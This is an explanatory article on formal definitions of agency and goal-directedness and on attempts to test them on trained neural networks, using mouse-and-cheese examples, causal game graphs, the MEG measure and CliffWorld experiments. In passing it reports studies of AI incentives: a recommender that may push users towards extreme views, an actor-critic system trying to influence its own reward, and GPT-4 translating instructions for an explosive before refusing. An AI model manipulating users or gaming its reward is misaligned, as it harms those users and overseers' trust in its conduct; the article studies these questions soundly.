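# Testing formal definitions of agency and goals against trained neural networks

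## What it takes to test a definition on a trained network

Most discussions of what advanced AI systems might do use the words "agent", "goal" and "world model", usually without an exact meaning. Over the past decade, researchers in machine learning, philosophy and AI safety have proposed mathematical definitions. Some set a condition that a system either meets or fails, and others give a number that anyone with the right data can compute. A smaller group of researchers has tested the definitions on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. Part of the motive is practical, because many worries about harm from AI concern systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and it is hard to look for such goals without some agreement on what counts as a goal.

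### What there is to observe

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps. Its input is a set of numbers representing, for example, a stretch of text or the layout of a maze. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored constants called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces an output, such as the next word or the next move. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over very many examples, in whatever direction improves a score. The developers choose the score and the examples, but they have to find out afterwards how the finished network achieves its score. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that Claude models learn in this way as "inscrutable to us,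 the model's developers".

An engineer who builds a thermostat can point to the dial that sets the target temperature, but no one has labelled any part of a trained network "goal" or "map". Whether the network has either depends on how we define the word and what we find when we examine the network.

There is a great deal to find, though. The philosopher David Lewis once imagined working out the beliefs and desires of a man named Karl from a complete physical description of him, and admitted that nobody could do this in real life. For an AI system, as Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out, the task is much closer to a real one, because researchers can have nearly all the relevant facts: the structure, the weights, the inputs and outputs, and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input.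 (The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input.)

An investigator can watch what the network does, record its activations, or interfere with it and see what changes. In a simple example of interfering, Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found activity inside the model that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

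### The mouse and the cheese

A small example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces most of the technical vocabulary. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and a piece of cheese lies to its left or its right with equal probability. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not.

The mouse's policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, by which it chooses a move given what it sees. It might always go towards the cheese, go towards it eight times in ten, flip a coin, or always turn left. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the mouse is supposed to prefer, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The average utility is then 1 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, 0.6 for one that does so eight times in ten, and 0 for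 one that flips a coin or always turns left. The units are arbitrary, since multiplying both numbers by ten doesn't change the ranking of policies.

A causal model of the scene has three variables: S, the side the cheese is on; D, the mouse's decision; and T, whether it gets the cheese. Arrows of direct influence run from S to D, because the mouse looks before it moves, and from both S and D to T. The probability of any full course of events is a product with one factor per variable:

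P(S, D, T) = P(S) × P(D given S) × P(T given S and D)

An intervention sets a variable from outside. If someone picks the mouse up and puts it down on the left, the middle factor drops out and the other two stay as they were. Seeing the mouse go left is different. If the mouse always follows the cheese, an observer who sees it go left can infer that the cheese is there. Carrying the mouse left gives the observer no information about where the cheese is, and the mouse then eats half the time.

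Most tasks involve more than one move. The standard model of step-by-step choice is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, and the next state depends only on that state and action. A mouse that can see the whole of a larger grid fits this model. If it can only smell which direction the cheese is in, the process is "partially observable", and the mouse may do better by remembering what it smelled before.

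Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy is. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the policy gave to the move it made. With natural logarithms, the mouse that always follows the cheese has entropy 0, the eight-in-ten mouse about 0.50, and the coin-flipper about 0.69. Cross-entropy measures how badly a prediction fits. It is the same average, except that p is the probability the predictor gave to the move. For the eight-in-ten mouse, a predictor that expects a coin flip has a cross-entropy of about 0.69. A predictor that gives the mouse an 80 per cent chance of following the cheese has about 0.50, the lowest possible, and an overconfident one that gives it 95 per cent has about 0.64. MacDermott and colleagues build their measure of goal-directedness from comparisons of this kind.

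If a small trained network replaces the mouse, we can observe its policy just as easily, and we can also inspect its activations. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from those activations. To build one, we record the activations over many trials, note where the cheese was each time, and train the probe to recover "left" or "right". If the probe succeeds on new trials, the activations contain information about the cheese's location, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

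Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the parts of a language model's activations that a truth probe relies on also affect the model's answers when it is instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They broke the activations into small components and ranked these by how heavily the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the True/False answers, compared with 6 per cent for components that only the probe weighted heavily and 1 per cent for random ones. On statements not used in the ranking, the difference between the first two groups was smaller, 12 per cent against 8.5, so the components that mattered mainly to the probe also had some effect on the answers.

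Intervening on the network solves this problem, but a failed intervention is hard to interpret. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues decoded the goal's approximate position from the activations of a language model navigating a grid. Replacing activations in a single layer did not change the model's moves, and only replacing them in all layers at once had an effect. One possible reason is redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which a network has several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so disabling one does not change it.

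### Is the goal in the behaviour or in the system?

Suppose the mouse reliably gets its cheese. Does it have the goal of getting cheese? The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached such questions through prediction. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent. People use design when they predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third strategy, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to decide what the thing ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act accordingly. In his view, having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

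Dennett responded to the objection that everything would pass this test. A lectern could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but he argued that this description predicts nothing new, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs to fit. He also denied that goals are therefore just a matter of the observer's interpretation. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it then works is a matter of fact. He imagined Martians who could compute a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics. They would still miss a real pattern if they failed to notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

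Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a version of the requirement that is easier to apply. Explaining a system's behavior by a goal is justified when the system does many physically different things that serve the goal and no single mechanism explains them all. A goal is a good explanation for a mouse that always reaches the cheese, whether it has to run left, run right, climb a wall or dig through sawdust, but a poor one for a mouse that can only turn towards a light above the cheese.

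The rival view is that a goal is a state inside the system. Dennett compared the corresponding view of belief to a view of viral infection, in which a person either has the virus or does not, and outside observers can only make educated guesses. If so, examining a system's internals could overrule any amount of behavioural evidence. Suppose one network works out where the cheese is and heads for it, while another has merely stored a move for every picture it has seen. If both make the same moves on those pictures, any measure of their behaviour on them must give both the same score. Someone who holds the rival view can still say that only the first network has the goal of reaching the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues, whose measure follows Dennett, concede that methods that examine internals could have advantages here, if they worked.

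Neither view is easy to apply to language models. The intentional stance works on animals partly because people already know roughly what animals want, and so can infer what they believe from what they do. With a language model, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, both the goals and the beliefs are in doubt, and many combinations fit the same behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) uses the same mouse to illustrate two problems with searching for inner states. Different systems can pursue cheese by quite different internal means, so there may be no common signature to look for. A mouse might also have learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any internal representation of cheese. The second problem seems smaller, since painting the cheese blue would settle what the mouse is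 after. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness capture only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept most of that and add that the fit is an objective fact.

The two views also overlap in practice. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is part of a line of mathematical work on systems that behave *as if* they had goals. One version of that approach applies this as-if interpretation to the system's internal states as well as its outward behaviour.

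### What can be tested about a definition

MacDermott and colleagues count a decision as goal-directed to the extent that one can predict it by assuming that it optimises some utility function. This is a proposal about how to use a term, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication. Chalmers expects that notions such as "goal" will need deliberate re-engineering for AI systems, and suggests a broad sense in which even a thermostat has a goal, whether or not it has a mind. People can reject such proposals as unhelpful, but no experiment could show them to be false. Experiments can, however, test several claims that usually accompany a definition.

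First, researchers must be able to compute the definition on a real system. A pocket calculator is enough for the mouse in the corridor. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues need to run many policies in the system's environment, and they warn that the computation may be intractable when there are many variables. Adding a second mouse makes the computation harder still. Rajcic and Søgaard note that when each agent's best move depends on the other's, the computation required by the standard methods grows exponentially. Researchers can often use an approximation instead, but then a bad result may come from the approximation rather than the definition.

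A definition should also sort the clear cases correctly. The cheese-follower should score high, the coin-flipper low, and the lectern should not count at all. This is hard because any behaviour maximises *some* utility function, namely the one that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. A usable definition has to exclude or penalise that function. Some of the odd cases in the literature are less damaging than they look. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as optimal as any other behaviour. The measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues gives every such mouse a score of zero, which seems fair because the situation offers no evidence either way.

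Testing a definition also requires a random-network control, which means running the same test on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Neuroscientists did an equivalent check in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions using the standard analysis of the time. Some popular methods for studying neural networks do badly on this control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used a common tool that splits a language model's activations into supposedly meaningful features, and scored how well a short description of each feature predicted when it was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. Other tests do distinguish the two. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked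 for readable features in single dimensions of the activations. With random weights, none of 175 candidates passed the threshold in two of the three models, and 11 passed in the third.

A sound test can give a positive result on a random network. Heap and colleagues point out that such a network still performs a basic computation and may preserve structure already in its input. Their random networks had features tied to one word or a few, and these features did not become more abstract from layer to layer, as they did in the trained networks. So if a random network meets some definition of "world model", the definition may be detecting something real that training did not put there. Anyone who wants the term to cover only what a network has learned then needs a stricter definition.

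Some definitions come with theorems, for instance that any system which performs well enough must have a certain internal structure, or that enough observation will reveal a system's goal. Even if the proof is correct, a theorem's assumptions may not hold for the network being tested. Arghal and colleagues cite a result that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, provided that the agent sees everything relevant, maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the experimenter can design those environments at will. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. If they are right, the theorem doesn't justify inferring a language model's goal from its behaviour.

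Finally, a definition can lead to a prediction that nobody would have made without it, which the lectern example did not provide. If the cheese was always on the left during training, "it wants the cheese" and "it turns left" describe the network's behavior in training equally well, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. If the cheese is then moved to the right, the two descriptions predict different moves.

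## Agents as systems that adapt to the effects of their actions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. For example, one could test a mouse by moving the cheese and seeing whether the mouse follows. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit fits the definition because it would set them differently if it learned that customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, since it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

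A rock can reduce the flow of water as well as a purpose-built plug, so a definition that considers only what a system does may count the rock as an agent. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal by Orseau and colleagues, which defines an agent as a system whose behaviour can be described briefly in terms of an objective. They add that the proposal doesn't help decide whether a system with only two possible moves is an agent, because its behaviour already has a very short description, although such a system can still adapt to the effects of its actions.

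### Variables and the rules behind them

Their mouse also starts in the middle of three squares, but it can't see the cheese. It chooses to go left or right (D). Because the floor is icy, the mouse's final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Arrows run from D to X and from X to U.

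D, X and U are object-level variables, which take a new value on every trial. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on the variables pointing to it. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of U is the rule for where the cheese goes, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. A mechanised causal graph contains all six variables and allows arrows between mechanisms. Causal modellers usually assume no such arrows exist. For instance, the physical law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. A policy that responds to how the world works violates this assumption, and Kenton and colleagues use such violations to detect agents.

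Someone who pushes the mouse to the left on a single trial intervenes on an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Someone who changes the ice for every trial, and lets the mouse learn about it, intervenes on a mechanism. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives these results:

| Chance of landing where it aimed (p) | Chance the cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left | Best move |
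|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |

A cheese-seeking mouse should switch to the left if the cheese is usually there, or if the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way. It would also switch if its values changed so that it got 1 for missing the cheese. If the ice carries the mouse the wrong way only slightly more often, the best move stays the same, so an experimenter who tried just p = 0.60 would wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't depend on the ice.

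### From experiments to a game graph

The first algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds the arrows between variables. To test for an arrow from W to V, it holds all the other variables fixed by intervention, sets W to different values, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it changes for at least one setting of the other variables, the algorithm draws the arrow. In the mouse example, testing every pair in both directions gives a chain of the three object-level variables, an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and two arrows into the policy, one from the slipperiness of the ice and one from the rule for the cheese.

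The same algorithm then works out which variables the mouse cares about for their own sake. Suppose the experimenters make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, and the mouse knows this. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. U has no downstream effects to cut, so the mouse still responds to changes in the cheese rule. That response must also stop when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, which shows that the mouse was adapting for the sake of consequences. An arrow between mechanisms that passes both checks is "terminal".

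The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, a utility if one leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable. The algorithm outputs a game graph, a diagram that safety researchers use to work out what an agent has an incentive to influence. A third algorithm converts a game graph back into a mechanised graph.

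Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct game graph under five assumptions. Among other things, every agent must respond optimally to every change of mechanism, which few trained networks could do. The experimenters must also be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like. Under weaker conditions, the method still finds the decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

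The procedure could also take a lot of computation. As written, it goes through every combination of values of the remaining variables for each ordered pair of variables. With 20 two-valued variables, there are 380 ordered pairs and up to 262,144 combinations for each. Replying to a comment on his 2022 AI Alignment Forum post announcing the paper, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but this accounts only for the number of pairs. He suggested merging variables where the procedure would take too much computation. He expected this to preserve whether there is any agent, though not the number of agents.

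### Mistakes in diagrams of AI systems

The paper applies the method to several machine-learning designs, including a content recommender that may learn to push users towards extreme views because such users are easier to predict. In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. They concluded from their game graph that the recommender would then have no incentive to change users' opinions.

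Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, then the predicted clicks, and then the recommender's policy. The recommender therefore adapts to its own influence on people, which the original graph could not represent. They acknowledge that the 2021 team probably had a different way of predicting clicks in mind.

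Another example is actor-critic learning, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor uses those estimates to choose actions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned this kind of incentive analysis because a reasonable-looking diagram, with the critic as the only agent, implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, when in practice it is. The algorithms instead identify both the actor and the critic as agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility falls as the squared error of that estimate grows. A coarser model of the same system, with fewer variables, contains one agent with an incentive to influence the reward. This only partly corrects the problem, because the existing incentive analysis covers single agents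 and the paper offers no replacement for two.

The mechanised graph also makes a smaller correction to an earlier diagram of systems whose actions a human can override. That diagram included the policy among the object-level variables, which could suggest that the agent sees each override before it acts. In the mechanised graph, the policy responds only to how overrides work in general.

The second algorithm also has reported failures. If a human and a robot share a utility, it merges them into one agent. If two agents each affect only the other's utility, it can miss one of them.

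In all these cases, Kenton and colleagues start from a diagram they assume is true, work out how ideal agents would respond, and compare the result with the diagram. This is a good way to find confusions in a diagram, but it doesn't test the definition on a running system.

### What adapts when the weights are frozen

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reason about neural networks in the same way. Because the weights are fixed after training, the learned policy generally won't adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. Training in a different environment would have produced a different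 policy, so they count the training process as the agent.

Testing a training process means training a new network for each setting of each mechanism. This is easy for a mouse that moves among three squares but infeasible for a large language model. The result would also reveal little about any particular network, because almost any successful training process responds to changes in its task. The critic in the actor-critic example only makes predictions. It still counts as an agent because training would fit it to different rewards if the rewards changed, and an image classifier would count for the same reason.

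If the cheese was always on the left in training, retraining also can't show whether the original network learned to seek the cheese or only to turn left. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the right and trains again, the new network will go right in either case, because the training process adapts to the cheese's new position.

*Agency from a causal perspective*, a post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, describes adaptation as coming in degrees and at different speeds. A species may evolve warmer fur, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. Some networks can adapt without retraining, as language models do when they learn something from the prompt. In the forum discussion, Everitt used the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from whatever made them. He thought that humans would qualify and that an ant probably wouldn't,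 but called his ideas on this half-developed.

### Who decides what counts as a mechanism

When a language model responds to new information in its prompt, it may have changed its policy, or it may have applied the same policy to a new input. Which description is right depends on which variables count as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difficulty with the mouse that can see the cheese. If the cheese's location is an object-level variable, the mouse has one unchanging policy, "go where the cheese is", and the algorithms in *Discovering Agents* find no agent. If the location is a mechanism that determines which move reaches the cheese, then moving the cheese changes the policy from "left" to "right", and the algorithms find an agent. The causal model is essentially the same in both cases, and the definition of a mechanism doesn't settle which description to use.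 MacDermott and colleagues avoid the choice by using a graded measure of goal-directedness that needs no mechanism variables.

Ryan Carey, a co-author of the 2021 recommender analysis, had made a similar objection in the comments on Kenton's post. A physical system doesn't come with its variables already divided, so researchers have to decide what counts as a policy and which of the things that shape it count as representations of the system's influence on the world. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition gave some conceptual clarity but mostly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

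Everitt replied that evolution in another environment would have given humans other reflexes. He therefore treats a reflex as the product of a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat is the product of its designers' decisions. On how to divide the variables, he pointed to an appendix that he thought the paper should have highlighted more. It describes an algorithm that repeatedly chooses an arm of a gambling machine and receives a reward. Its policy in round two depends on the arm and reward in round one, and that reward depends on the machine's payout rule. Leaving the first arm and reward out of the graph therefore gives a direct arrow from the payout rule to the later policy. Merging the two rounds' policies into one variable, and their payout rules into another, gives a mechanised graph. The second algorithm then labels the arm a decision and the reward a utility.

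This answer works well for reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the setup defines the rounds. It works less well for a system that can change its policy in the middle of a round, as a person can after one surprising event. For a language model, a round could be a message, a conversation or a whole training run, and "policy" would mean something different in each case.

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In a graph with a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is labelled the decision and accuracy the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, or the utility if accuracy is left out instead. This dependence seems less serious than Carey's objection, since each graph sensibly describes the same design process.

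### The nearest experiments

No one appears to have published results from running these algorithms on a trained network. Everitt wrote in the forum discussion that the work's main value was conceptual and that the existence of practical algorithms was "almost irrelevant". The closest later test is in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Under its definition, a system intends an outcome if it would act differently if that outcome were guaranteed. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay him regardless, so he intends only the payment.

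Ward and colleagues applied this definition to networks that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One network had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of it instead, the network still carried on to the end of the level, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Another network, trained with coins in many places, went to the coin wherever it was, and they conclude that this network did intend to get it. The full definition requires checking every combination of outcomes, which they could not do, so the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

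Both networks were frozen, and their input included the coin's position, so one could say that the second network followed a single fixed policy of going to the coin. Still, the experiment distinguished two networks with different goals, which retraining could not have done.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 by adding sentences to its prompts. When a user asked about taking aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to get emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek help.

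In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition gives the strange result that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence was a poor intervention because it changed more than the outcome it was supposed to guarantee.

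## Goal-directedness as predictability from a utility function

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues built on Dennett's idea, scores a system by how well a goal predicts its behaviour. The hard part is working out what behaviour a goal predicts. Predicting that the system will always do whatever serves the goal best is too strict, because a single wrong turn would refute the prediction. The mouse that follows the cheese eight times in ten would then have no goal.

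### One prediction for each level of success

MacDermott and colleagues instead derive a separate prediction for each level of success. For every average utility that some policy achieves, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the least committed probability distribution that fits the known facts. They then find which of these policies best predicts the observed one, and subtract the score that uniform guessing would get:

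MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d given s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here m ranges over a set of policies containing the most random policy for each attainable average utility. The sum runs over the system's decisions, s is what the system observes before a decision, d is the action it chooses, and n is the number of available actions. E is the average over the observed policy's behavior.

For the mouse in the corridor, with utility +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the most random policies all have the form

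P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the mouse flips a coin, and as β grows it follows the cheese more reliably. Setting β = log 2 gives 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse that follows the cheese eight times in ten. The average log-probability of that prediction is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats (the unit of information when the logarithms are natural). For the mouse that always follows the cheese, the best β is infinite. Each move then has probability 1 and log-probability 0, so this mouse scores 0.69 nats.

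MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Ten moves by the perfect mouse are 1,024 times as probable if it is pursuing the cheese as if it chooses each move by coin flip. For the mouse that moves toward the cheese eight times in ten, the ratio is typically about seven.

The table below shows the formula's results for five mice, first for utility functions that depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, then for those that depend only on which side it ends up on.

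| Mouse | Score for the cheese | Score for its final position |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese eight times in ten | 0.19 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always runs from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

The mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but assuming it has any preference about cheese doesn't help predict what it does. Assuming any preference about sides doesn't help predict the mouse that follows the cheese either, because it ends up on each side half the time.

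A score is never negative, because the uniform policy is always one of the candidates. The maximum score is the sum of log n over all the decisions, and a policy reaches it if it is the only optimal one. Longer tasks have higher maximum scores because they offer more chances to see evidence, so scores from tasks of different lengths are hard to compare.

Multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. Under a simpler method that fixes β at 1, multiplying does change the score. Doubling the rewards would improve the average log-probability of the perfect mouse's moves from −0.13 to −0.018, although the mouse had not changed. Under the full definition, doubling the rewards only halves the best β.

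The constant can also be negative, so a utility function and its negation give the same score, and the mouse that always runs from the cheese scores as high as the one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the measure is meant to capture how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and systematic failure is as unlikely to be an accident as systematic success. They suggest that anyone who would rather call such failure negative goal-directedness could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than random.

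They also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. In that case, every policy has the same average utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is the uniform one, and the formula subtracts the uniform policy's accuracy from itself.

### Computing the score

In a Markov decision process, soft value iteration finds the most random policies by working backwards from the last step. An action's value is its immediate utility plus a soft maximum of the values available at the next step, (1/β) log Σ exp(β × value). The resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). The algorithm for a known utility function tries some β, computes this policy and compares its average utility with that of the observed policy. It raises β if the observed policy's average utility is higher and lowers β if it is lower. Predictive accuracy has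 only one peak as β varies, so the search can't stop at a lower one.

This search uses only the observed policy's average utility, so two policies with the same average get the same score, however differently they behave. A mouse that always follows the cheese to the left, but follows it to the right only six times in ten, also scores 0.19. For a given utility function, the measure ranks all policies that beat chance by average utility, so it can't distinguish a mouse that makes little effort from one that lacks skill. A later measure is meant to distinguish them by comparing a system's performance with what the system is capable of.

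When the goal is unknown, the score is the highest that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. The score depends more on the details of behaviour in this case, because different utility functions can fit different regularities. A second algorithm searches for this maximum by representing the utility function as a neural network and adjusting its weights together with β. The search can miss the best utility function, so in general it gives only a lower bound on the true score. Both algorithms assume that the system sees the full state of its environment, although the definition covers systems that see only part of it.

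### Tests in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues ran two experiments in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square up. It receives +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. When the researchers treated the utility function as unknown, they searched over functions of the agent's position.

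One experiment used policies that choose the best action except a fraction ε of the time. With ε at 0.1, the score was 2.4 for the real reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. Both scores fell as ε rose, to 0.95 and 11.0 at 0.3, to 0.20 and 2.9 at 0.5, and to below 0.01 and about 0.1 from 0.7 upwards.

The score for the real reward had to fall, since more mistakes mean less reward, but the size of the fall is surprising. The optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 in the other experiment, and a policy that chose the best action nine times in ten scored only about 6 per cent of that. The cliff is a likely reason, because a few slips there lose a lot of reward. The unknown-utility score fell much less, presumably because some utility function with a smaller penalty for the cliff predicted these policies better.

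The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to four, and scored the optimal policy for each size.

| Goal squares | Score for the real reward | Best score found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward fell by about half as goal squares were added, though it rose slightly between three squares and four. It fell because doing well on a task is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies do well on it. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the optimal policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behaviour well, and fewer policies do well on it by accident. With one goal square, the utility function found by the search scored lower than the real reward. The real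 reward is itself a function of position, so the search evidently missed a better answer.

Both experiments ran on a laptop and used optimal policies, with or without added mistakes. Neither scored the behaviour of a trained network.

### Goals against simpler explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to identify which goal a system has by inferring a reward function from its behaviour, whereas MacDermott and colleagues measure how far the system has a goal at all. They adapted their model of behaviour from maximum causal entropy, Brian Ziebart's version of the method. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that this version assumes the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so an occasional mistake doesn't rule out a reward function. "Causal" means that the bonus counts only the randomness in the agent's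 own choices, given what it knew at the time. If randomness in the environment counted too, the method would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, such as walking beside a windy cliff. Ziebart's method uses a weighted sum of fixed features as the reward function, while MEG works with any utility function.

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some differences between them, such as a change of scale, are harmless. Gleave and Toyer note that others would change the best behaviour, but perhaps only in situations that the demonstrations never covered. MEG avoids part of this problem because it measures only how well the best utility function predicts behaviour, so the score is the same if several functions predict equally well. The problem remains for anyone who wants to identify the goal. In CliffWorld, the search would suggest that an agent built for four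 goal squares wanted only the nearest ones.

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal only with random guessing, so the mouse that always turns left gets the maximum score for its final position, even if a simple reflex explains everything it does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a more demanding comparison. It calculates the probability that a system is an agent, which pursues some goal with occasional mistakes, rather than a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs. Each possibility starts at 50 per cent, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities as the system moves.

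In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis covered the goals of reaching each balloon, and the device hypothesis covered rules that choose a move from the previous move and whatever is directly ahead. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent hypothesis by more than 900 to 1. They also favoured it when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The odds strongly favoured the device hypothesis when the triangle ran in circles. They also favoured the device hypothesis when the triangle followed the walls, because the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicted its moves better, although an observer might say that it wanted to avoid the walls. Both hypotheses fitted random movement badly, and the device hypothesis received a probability of 0.92.

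This handles reflexes better than MEG does, but the result depends on which devices are on the list and how probable each is assumed to be at the start. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their probability subjective. Their ideal version includes every possible program and halves its initial probability with each extra bit of length. The devices then include programs that plan towards a goal, which limits how much more probable the agent hypothesis can become than the device hypothesis. They suggest penalising slow programs to reduce this problem. For neural networks, the comparison also depends on how one describes the device. The weights of AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the board game Go, are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win" is very short.

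### Which variables and which situations

MEG depends heavily on which variables the utility function may use. If it may use everything the system sees and does, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because a utility function can be made to fit it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful. If the variables leave out what a system is pursuing, its score will be misleadingly low. Recording the same outcome in two categories instead of twenty can also change the score.

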